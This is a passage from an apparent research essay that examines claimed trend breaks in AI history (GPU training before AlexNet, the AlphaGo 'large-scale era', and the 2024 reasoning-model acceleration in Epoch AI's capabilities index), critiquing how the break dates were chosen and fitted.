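This is a better way to choose a date than picking the most famous system. It comes close to dating the break independently, since someone could have made the same argument without a compute chart. But the authors had seen their chart, and they support the date with examples instead of a measurement. Summaries of the paper also give the date inconsistently. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the start of the era somewhere between 2010 and 2012. Heim (2023), a summary with the same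 title by one of the paper's authors, gives 2012 in one paragraph and 2010–2012 in another.

### GPUs before AlexNet

Much of the documentation on the history of GPU training comes from people with a stake in it. Before 2007, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to restate the problem as a set of graphics operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). A few researchers did so anyway, with modest gains in speed. Steinkraus and colleagues ran a small network on a GPU in 2005, and Chellapilla and colleagues did the same in 2006 with a convolutional network, the type of image-recognition network that AlexNet belongs to.

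In 2007 the chip company Nvidia developed CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks 12 to 72 times faster on one graphics card than on a dual-core processor, with the largest gains for the largest networks. A network with 100 million adjustable parameters took about a day to train, when it would have taken several weeks on the processor. The published networks of the same kind that they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, while AlexNet would later have 60 million.

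In March 2010, Cireşan and colleagues reported training about 40 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. They used this speed to train a plain, old-fashioned network that set a record on MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digit recognition, with an error rate of 0.35%. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. By January 2011 the group had moved on to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes training large ones in days instead of months, partly on a GTX 580 graphics card. In March, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a GPU speedup of more than 50-fold.

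The group's networks then won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with an error rate of 0.56%, about half the human rate of 1.19%. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote these papers, calls this the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition. He is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the date and the score are not in doubt.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, the same model that Cireşan and colleagues had been using 20 months earlier. Krizhevsky and his co-authors compare the way they split the network across two cards to an earlier design by Cireşan's group, and they do not claim to have discovered GPU training. The scale of the problem, however, was new. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled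 photographs in 1,000 categories, and AlexNet's error rate in the contest was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

### The date the GPU story would have given

A historian in 2013 who knew all of this but had never seen a chart of training compute could have defended several dates for when GPUs should have started to push up the compute behind leading systems. GPUs became practical to program in 2007. The first large published gains for deep networks came in 2009, and GPU-trained networks were setting records by 2010. A historian who thought that most researchers change their methods only after a public victory might have chosen 2012, or even 2013 to allow them time to react.

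If GPUs started the rise in training compute, the most natural date for the break is probably 2009 or 2010, when the hardware, the software and a demonstration were all in place. Taken alone, the GPU explanation is therefore evidence against AlexNet's date. But it also allows for a range of five years or more, which includes OpenAI's 2012, Sevilla and colleagues' 2010 and the crossing point in 2008 or 2009. Because the explanation fits all of these dates, matching one of them gives it little support.

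OpenAI's 2018 post says that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues say that using them to train large models was already common by 2010. Both statements could be true of different groups of researchers, but neither source gives a number. Counting the share of each year's well-known systems that were trained on GPUs could narrow the range, and the data would be fairly easy to collect from published papers. The year in which the share rose most steeply would give an independent date for a break.

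### A 50-fold gain and 21 doublings

Timing is the smaller problem for the GPU story. The larger one is the shape of the change it predicts.

A researcher who switches from an ordinary processor to a GPU that is 50 times as fast can do 50 times as much computation in the same time, a gain of about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6). The switch happens only once, and afterward the researcher's compute grows as fast as GPUs improve. If GPUs improve at about the same rate as ordinary processors did, the result is a level shift of about 5.6 doublings, but the chart shows a slope change that lasted at least until 2022.

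The sums for ten years look like this:

| | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years at a doubling time of 5.7 months | 21.1 | about 2.2 million-fold |
| Ten years at the old doubling time of 21.3 months | 5.6 | 50-fold |
| One-off switch to GPUs | 5.6 | 50-fold |
| Left to explain | 9.8 | almost 900-fold |

The old trend and the switch to GPUs each account for 5.6 doublings, which is a coincidence. Together they account for a 2,500-fold rise, a little over half of the doublings. The switch accounts for about a third of the 15.4 doublings that the old trend doesn't cover. The rest has to come from larger budgets, more chips working in parallel, longer training, or chips that improved faster than the old trend.

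OpenAI's worked examples show that some of the rise in training compute came from using more GPUs for longer. Xception, an image-recognition network from a few years after AlexNet, took 60 GPUs and 30 days, or 1,800 GPU-days compared with AlexNet's 11. Each GPU was also about five times as fast as AlexNet's. The roughly 160-fold increase in GPU-days accounts for 7.4 doublings of compute, and the faster chips account for 2.4. Both systems used GPUs, so the switch to GPUs did not contribute to the increase between them.

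Amodei and Hernandez reached much the same conclusion in 2018. They wrote that better chips had helped, but that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Their post, which made the chart famous, therefore gives a somewhat different explanation from the one that became associated with AlexNet.

Heim compares the growth in training compute with the growth in supercomputer speed. Over twelve years, training compute grew about 50 million-fold, or nearly 26 doublings, while the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer grew about 245-fold, or eight doublings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlexNet started from two graphics cards, far below the scale of a supercomputer. But that low starting point also partly explains the difference, since training runs could grow much faster than the largest machines for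 as long as they used only a small fraction of the computing power that money could buy.

A one-time gain from GPUs (a level shift) could still have looked like a faster trend, because laboratories did not all switch at once. If a 50-fold gain is spread evenly over four years and added to the old trend, compute doubles about every six months during the transition, almost exactly as the chart shows. If the switch takes six years, the doubling time is eight months. For 2010 to 2016 alone, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months, with an interval of 3.9 to 8.5. On the evidence available in 2016, a slow level shift would have been difficult to rule out, and extending the steep line would have been a considerable risk. But growth hardly slowed in the following years, by which time everyone had switched, and this counts against a pure level shift.

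### Whether AlexNet caused the spending

A defender of the 2012 date can accept all of this and argue that AlexNet mattered for its effect on spending rather than for its hardware. On this view, AlexNet won a public contest by a wide margin with a method that clearly improved with scale, which persuaded companies to pay for larger and larger training runs. Growing budgets change the slope of the trend, so this explanation fits the chart much better than the GPU explanation does.

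The idea that AlexNet started the rise in training compute fits the timing less well, because some researchers were already spending heavily on compute. Le, Ranzato and colleagues presented *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* at a conference that opened on 26 June 2012, three months before AlexNet's win. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from that week, describes how the project had scaled deep learning up to 16,000 processor cores and moved well past the previous state of the art just by using more computation. AlexNet cannot have prompted that work, which didn't depend on the GPU breakthrough either. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* treats GPUs and large clusters of machines as separate routes to more computing power, and researchers were pursuing both.

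Larger training runs followed AlexNet only after a delay. According to OpenAI's post, most notable results between 2012 and 2014 still used one to eight GPUs, because few people had the infrastructure to train on more. Runs with 10 to 100 GPUs came in 2014 to 2016. Krizhevsky and his co-authors do not seem to have expected a spending race. They wrote that their results should improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", which is close to a forecast that the old trend would continue.

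If budgets only took off around 2014, the steep line could have had two successive causes. The switch to GPUs would have driven growth from about 2009, and rising spending would have sustained it as the gains from that switch ran out. The two growth rates would only need to be roughly similar to look like a single straight line, because there are only about 20 systems between 2010 and 2016 and they are widely scattered. In that case, no single event would explain the bend, and AlexNet might have done a lot to keep growth going after 2013 without having started it.

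Spending records could test whether AlexNet caused the rise in training compute. The most useful would show how many chips the leading laboratories bought or rented each quarter from 2010 to 2014. If AlexNet was the cause, purchases should be fairly flat until late 2012 and then grow, first in image recognition, where AlexNet won, and later in speech, where researchers had already been convinced for other reasons. Budget requests and planning documents that cite the ImageNet result would be direct evidence. If purchases were already growing at the later rate in 2010 and 2011, AlexNet did not start the trend.

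Published cost figures start too late to help. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Sevilla and colleagues give separate trends in training compute for images (a doubling time of 6 months) and language (4.8 months), but both start in 2009 and assume a constant rate, so they cannot show which field sped up first.

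### How the trend has held up

OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months quickly went out of date. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. OpenAI had hedged about the long run, but had warned against being confident that the trend would end in the short term.

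The slower estimate from 2022 has held up much better. A September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months, and attributes most of this growth to increased spending. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth among the largest runs since 2018 to the use of more chips and about a third to longer training.

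Epoch AI currently estimates in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's total, or 30 doublings in 154 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet until July 2025, the largest known run would have been about 40,000 times larger.

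## AlphaGo and the proposed large-scale era

In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. Sevilla and colleagues treated AlphaGo as the start of a third era in training compute. They argued that the steep trend from around 2010 continued, but that from late 2015 a separate group of models used more compute than that trend, because large companies had begun paying for much bigger training runs.

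The paper is inconsistent about how far above. The abstract gives 10 to 100 times as much compute, and the conclusion gives 100 to 1,000 times. The size of the group also varies between tables, from 16 models to 20. These are the fits for 2016 to 2022:

| Models | Number | Start of line | End of line | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 6.7 months (4.9 to 10.0) |
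| Regular-scale | 60 | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.9 months (4.4 to 7.9) |
| Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10.7 months (7.9 to 25.6) |

The large-scale line starts about 1,300 times above the regular one and ends about 30 times above it. The proposed break is therefore a level shift for some models, followed by slower growth than among the rest. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth might be noise, since they had data on so few large models.

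### Sorting models by height

The paper assigns models to the large-scale group as follows.

1. Take the logarithm of the compute used to train a model published after the start of 2016.
2. Find the average and the standard deviation of the same logarithm for all models published within two years of it.
3. Subtract the average from the model's own value and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the model's Z-value.
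4. Call the model large-scale if its Z-value is at least 0.76.

Sevilla and colleagues first marked the large models by eye and then chose the threshold of 0.76 to reproduce those choices, so the number has no independent meaning.

Stella Biderman, an AI researcher thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, objected to the separate large-scale category as soon as Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in February 2022. Writing as StellaAthena, she called the distinction "rather suspicious". It looked to her as if they had taken a handful of the most expensive models each year and given them a different label. She asked why they had left out the large language models Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers.

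Jaime Sevilla replied that it was reasonable to be suspicious, and that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". He listed 13 models that could reasonably go on either side of the line, which is a lot for a group of about 20. But he defended the era, arguing that without it, compute seems to double very fast until 2017 and then more slowly, which he thought explained the jumps around 2016 less well.

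He and his co-authors later tested lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but Biderman's objection applies to any threshold, because fitting a separate line through the highest points will always produce a second line above the first.

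By a rough calculation, this could explain nearly all of the third era. If there were only one trend, with models scattered around it in a bell curve, about 22% of them would still have Z-values above 0.76. That is about 19 of the 83 models in the threshold check, and 20 met the rule.

The cut would also make the two groups look far apart. In a bell curve, the average of the points above this cut is 1.7 standard deviations higher than the average of those below it. Judging by how well a single line fits the years 2016 to 2022, one standard deviation was a little over one order of magnitude, so the cut alone would separate the groups by a factor of roughly 100. The paper's two lines differ by a factor of about 200 halfway through the period. The upper line would also fit its points closely, because the rule removes any point far below it.

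If the models formed two separate groups, few should fall between them. The threshold check found 12 models with Z-values between 0.54 and 0.76, where a single bell curve would predict about six. These counts are small, but there is no sign of a gap at the paper's threshold.

Sevilla and colleagues saw support for the split because the regular trend continued after 2016. The trend line for 2010 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the later line for regular-scale models starts at the same level. With the large models included, the later line starts about three times higher. But Sevilla and colleagues removed high points only from the later years, and removing the top 22% of a bell curve with this much scatter lowers the average by about a factor of three. That removal would be enough to make the two lines roughly meet. The same rule would probably have classed four or five of the 20 models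 from 2010 to 2016 as "large-scale", well before AlphaGo.

### Record-setting models, with and without AlphaGo

The best evidence for a jump comes from an appendix that looks only at models that set compute records, without using the Z-value rule. The line through the records from 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the line through the later records starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a thousand times higher.

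Two later versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, account for some of that. They came out in 2017 and used so much compute that no other model set a record for years afterward. When Sevilla and colleagues leave them out, the number of later record-setters rises from seven to nine, because some models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count. The later line then starts at 1 × 10²¹ FLOP and explains 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

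A 300-fold jump remains even without those two systems. At the earlier records' doubling time of 7.2 months, that is about five years of growth. However, only seven models come before the jump and nine after it, and the paper cautions against fitting trends to records because outliers dominate them. These models support a burst of unusually large runs around 2016, but they are too few to show that the burst began a separate trend.

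The proposed large-scale era begins with AlphaGo, but its trend looks regular only if AlphaGo's two largest successors are removed, which makes the era's start date slightly awkward.

### What Epoch AI did with the era in 2024

Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions, and asked in their summary whether the large-scale trend might be noise. That summary now refers readers to the paper's 2024 successor, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*.

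The new study merged the large-scale models back into the rest. It had 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 98 from 2010 onwards in the older paper. It also replaced the Z-value rule with a simpler one that counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The new rule still selects models for their high compute, but it applies to every year, so the group can't begin in 2015 merely because the rule starts there.

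The training compute of all notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI found that models with a change in slope or a jump did not reliably fit the data better than one straight line. The compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year. When Epoch AI applied the 2022 paper's Z-value rule to the same data from 2010 onwards, the compute of the models classed as large-scale grew 3.7-fold a year, doubling every 6.4 months. This is much closer to the overall trend than to the 10-month doubling time that paper reported.

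By then, Epoch AI could also check the slopes against newer models. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Fourfold growth a year from there gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁵. The 2022 paper's headline doubling time for the large-scale era, 9.9 months, gives only about 6 × 10²⁴. Even 7.7 months, the fast end of the paper's interval, gives less than a third of the Gemini Ultra estimate.

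Epoch AI found a later break in the frontier series, which was a slowdown. The best-fitting of the many break dates it tested was the start of 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth after the break was 4.2-fold a year. The break improves the fit so much that correcting for the number of dates tested would hardly matter.

The fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from 2017. Epoch AI writes that they "single-handedly warp" the frontier trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Including them lowers estimated growth after the break from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, which would change a ten-year forecast by a factor of 11.

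Epoch AI leaves them out because they are unusual examples of machine learning: most of their training compute was used to simulate games to generate data. That is a fair reason, but analysts who already know which points change the trend can usually find something unusual about those points. Reporting both fits, as Epoch AI does, is safer.

The 2024 study does not rule out a jump around 2016, because its models allow only one break, and a search for one break in a trending series can miss a second. When Epoch AI allows for a jump and excludes the two AlphaGo systems, the interval for the break's date runs from September 2014 to June 2020. That range includes AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, so the data are consistent with a break at AlphaGo but do not require one.

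### Self-play as the cause

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns by playing against itself. It can use almost unlimited compute because the program can always generate more games. If self-play had started a lasting trend in late 2015, most later large models should have used it.

Few of them were. The flagship projects that Sevilla and colleagues name include AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, but also GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. The 13 borderline models are even less favourable to the idea:

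| Type | Borderline models |
|---|---|
| Games | OpenAI Five, Libratus |
| Search for better network designs | NASv3 |
| Language | Megatron-LM, T5-3B, Turing NLG, GShard, Switch, Pangu-α, HyperClova |
| Images | iGPT-XL, DALL-E |
| Proteins | ProtT5-XXL |

Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models after 2020, were also language models. Epoch AI estimates that language models caught up with the overall frontier around mid-2020.

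Games also had the least clear trend in compute, when they should have had the clearest. The interval around the growth rate for the 13 game-playing systems is so wide that it includes shrinking compute. The timing doesn't quite fit either. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui learned from a large collection of human games before playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, came two years later.

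Self-play is a good explanation for why AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are so high on the chart, but it doesn't account well for an era that continued with GPT-3, which was trained without self-play.

### Company budgets as the cause

Sevilla and colleagues preferred a different cause, a sudden increase in what companies were willing to spend on flagship projects. This fits the later models much better, since a company can spend a large budget on a language model as easily as on a Go program. It would also produce the level shift they proposed.

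The paper has no record of budgets. It states that larger budgets "presumably" let companies break the earlier trend, and it offers only a few rough cost estimates by outsiders: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. By these estimates, spending on flagship projects fell by almost 90% in three years.

The cost estimates are probably not comparable. If they were, the price of computing would have fallen more than tenfold in under three years, because GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Outsiders also tend to calculate such costs from a project's compute. An estimate made that way is the compute estimate converted to dollars, so it cannot date the break independently.

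If budgets were the cause, AlphaGo was probably only the first visible case. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, more than a year before the match with Fan Hui, and someone must have approved the computing budget before training began. The match date only shows when the public could see the result. As with AlexNet, if spending records showed a jump at many companies in the same year, they could supply an independent date, perhaps one earlier than AlphaGo. A jump at DeepMind alone would mean that AlphaGo was an expensive project rather than the start of an era.

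AlphaGo may also have encouraged other companies to spend more. If so, their budgets should have risen after January 2016, when DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether AlphaGo was a unique project, and said it was hard to tell without inside knowledge.

### The playing strength of Go programs

AlphaGo also stands out in a much older series, the strength of Go programs. Players usually measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If one player is d points stronger, the expected share of wins is

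1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games, and a lead of 800 points means winning 99%.

The day before AlphaGo's match with the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which argued that hardware explained much of the jump. He used DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different machines. The table combines his figures with a rating for Ke Jie, the top player of 2017, from the World Economic Forum (2017).

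| Program or player | Hardware while playing | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, an earlier program | Slightly fewer than 48 CPUs, no GPU | A little below 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | Well over 3,000 |
| Lee Sedol | | 3,500 |
| Ke Jie | | 3,700 |

On similar hardware, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The remaining 800 points or more came from running it on 40 times as many processors and 280 times as many GPUs, which is 5.3 and 8.1 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, a Go programmer with a fixed budget would have had to wait 11 to 16 years for that much hardware. AlphaGo could therefore be more than a decade ahead of the trend in strength over time, yet close to the trend for programs on equal hardware.

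Other programs had also been improving quickly. In the months before DeepMind's announcement, Facebook's darkfmcts3 gained two or three dan (the amateur master grades) and reached 5 dan on a popular Go server, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and forecast superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade. Their forecasts could differ this much because progress had slowed for several years after 2011 and then picked up again.

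Brundage thought AlphaGo had probably gained something over earlier programs on equal hardware, and might have been a few years ahead of the trend. He also reported that AlphaGo beat existing programs even without the search through possible moves that they all relied on, which suggests that its neural networks were a real advance.

His comparison leaves out training. The versions of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests differed in the hardware they used to choose moves, but even the smallest benefited from DeepMind's expensive training. Matching the hardware used during play therefore makes the contest look more equal than it was. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) also noted that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors, but judged it notably stronger.

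### Whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress, measures a sudden advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. It calls an advance of ten years or more a substantial discontinuity. In its completed case studies (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated in 2021), it found no discontinuity of that size in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared.

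Go is not among the completed cases. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a claim that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but says the group had not investigated the claim. The closest thing to an assessment is Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), which finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. Progress that was slow overall could still have included a large jump near the end. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on the group's data, describes gradual progress followed by "a pretty big leap" with AlphaGo.

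The series is too rough to settle the matter. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots public games between people and leading programs from 1989 to 2017. Putting these games on one scale requires assuming that a handicap stone means the same at every level and that different countries' ratings are equivalent. The programs also ran on very different hardware. Those at one event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

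The site also lists possible causes and their dates. Programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go in late 2014, and large companies began to sponsor Go programs openly in early 2016, though probably earlier in private. A break in Go strength caused by neural networks would date to about a year before AlphaGo's first win, when several teams started using them, while one caused by corporate sponsorship would fall between then and 2016. AlphaGo had both neural networks and a corporate sponsor, and a chart of ratings cannot separate their effects.

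Progress after AlphaGo's first matches was also fast. Grace reports that DeepMind's October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May, a gain of about 360 Elo points. This is more than a single jump in late 2015 would explain, although both versions came from the same laboratory.

DeepMind put a large team and a great deal of computing into Go, which raised AlphaGo on the charts of both Go strength and training compute. The two jumps would have coincided even if no other company had changed its budget, so the jump in Go strength does not confirm the break in training compute.

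## Reasoning models and the 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

OpenAI's o1 marks a proposed break in what AI systems can do, whereas AlexNet and AlphaGo mark proposed breaks in the computing power behind them. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two early versions of o1, called o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which are language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

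Epoch AI measures the general capability of language models with a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI published three analyses of that acceleration between December 2025 and September 2026. The first estimated from the data that the faster trend began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview and o1-mini came out. The last starts the faster trend with those two models. The difference between the two dates depends mostly on whether the fitted lines are required to meet.

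### How the index works

A single benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

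score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Rearranging the equation gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α·(C − D),

so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by exp(α).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

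The method estimates every C, D and α together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not force the resulting scores to rise steadily over time.

The equation does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets both by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. All other scores can change when new results are added. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 154.0 in the December 2025 data and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

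The spacing of the scale matters more than its zero point when dating a break. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. This assumes that the same shape of curve fits every benchmark. If the curve fits newer benchmarks badly, the scale may be stretched at the top, and the trend could bend even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

The index also depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly untrue. Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that involves images. Adding several new benchmarks in one field would raise the scores of models that are good at it.

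### December 2025: a search over 5,000 dates

Epoch AI first dated the acceleration by searching for it:

1. Calculate the ECI for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. (The standard index starts in 2023, so this meant accepting some older models with few benchmark results.)
2. Keep only the models that beat every earlier one, which left 17.
3. Choose 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the range.
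4. At each date, fit a hinge.
5. Keep the date with the smallest sum of squared distances between the points and the lines.

The best date for the break was 8 April 2024. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. Epoch AI repeated the procedure on resampled data and got a 90% interval for the date of 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

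To judge whether the bend was real, Epoch AI compared the hinge with a single line using two standard scores, the AIC and the BIC. Both combine a measure of misfit with a penalty for complexity, and lower is better. For n points, a sum of squares SSE and k coefficients, they are

AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln(n)

The hinge has four coefficients, including the break date, which Epoch AI correctly counted because it had searched for it. The hinge's BIC was 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, and its AIC was 43.6, against 48.8. Epoch AI reads the BIC as favouring the hinge by a factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence.

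These scores imply a residual sum of squares of about 237 for the single line and 138 for the hinge. The hinge has three coefficients apart from the date, one of them added by the break, so with 17 points the F statistic is (237 − 138) divided by 138/14, or about 10. That is above the critical value of 8.68 that Andrews gives for a break date searched over the middle 70% of a long series without a trend.

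But this series has only 17 points, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom, so the test statistic at one fixed date has to reach about 12.6 to be as rare as 8.68 is in a long series. By this rough conversion, the December data alone fall a little short of showing that the trend bent at all.

Epoch AI also resampled the frontier 2,000 times and found that the hinge scored better than the single line in 90% of cases on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This suggests that the result does not depend heavily on any one model. It is weaker evidence against a false alarm, because samples drawn from a series that bends by chance will usually bend too. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require simulating series with no break, as in Hansen's bootstrap.

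The accompanying text says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. It also mentions a similar speed-up in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024.

### April 2026: predicting models the curves had not seen

The second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested which of eight curves would have given the best forecasts. One was a single straight line, one was a line with an optional bend, and five were smooth curves that get steeper over time. The eighth consisted of two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

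Epoch AI tested each curve on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a second version of WeirdML. It fitted the curve to the early part of each series and measured how well it predicted the results of models from the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one more model to the early part each time. For the ECI, the first early part ended in June 2024.

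The pair of lines did best across the first three measures. On those lines, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

A forecasting test is harder to pass by chance than a search, because a curve that only fits noise usually predicts badly. Alexander Barry, who worked on the report and now leads Epoch AI's work on the index, wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that the evidence for an acceleration with reasoning models was now "pretty conclusive".

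The test somewhat favored the pair of lines, however, because fitting them used information that the other seven curves lacked about which kind of model each release was. Epoch AI chose that division in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. Several of the smooth curves also performed well on individual measures, and a smooth curve has no break date. In its notes on future work, Epoch AI accepts that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

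### September 2026: a line that starts with o1

The third analysis dropped the search for a break. Epoch AI took all the ECI scores from 2023 onwards, divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups, and fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record in each group. The reasoning line uses 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line uses 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year.

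The ratio between the two rates is larger than in December, mainly because the older rate fell from 8.3 to 6.4. It fell partly because the series no longer includes the four models from late 2021 and early 2022 that began the December series. Their scores climb from 104 to 119 in just over three months, and without them the older trend begins at GPT-4 and looks much flatter.

### An interval that ends before o1

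The December interval ends on 19 August 2024, 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's own search makes it unlikely that reasoning models started the faster trend, because that trend began before they were released. Describing April and September as roughly the same time does not resolve this problem.

There is a good reply to this, and it concerns the hinge. A hinge allows a change in slope but no jump. Suppose that the frontier really did jump by d points at time T, and that it then grew c points a year faster than before. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one at

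T − d/c.

In the September 2026 lines, the reasoning line is at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises 14.2 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6.4, a difference of 7.8, so the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024.

A hinge fit that has to join these two trends will put the bend too early. The bend may not fall exactly where the trends cross, because the fit can also adjust their slopes. Epoch AI's April date falls between the crossing point and the release of o1.

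Epoch AI published the scores, so this can be checked on the December data. The table shows four fits to the same 17 frontier models. The first two are Epoch AI's, and the last two are new fits with the break fixed at the release of o1-preview and o1-mini.

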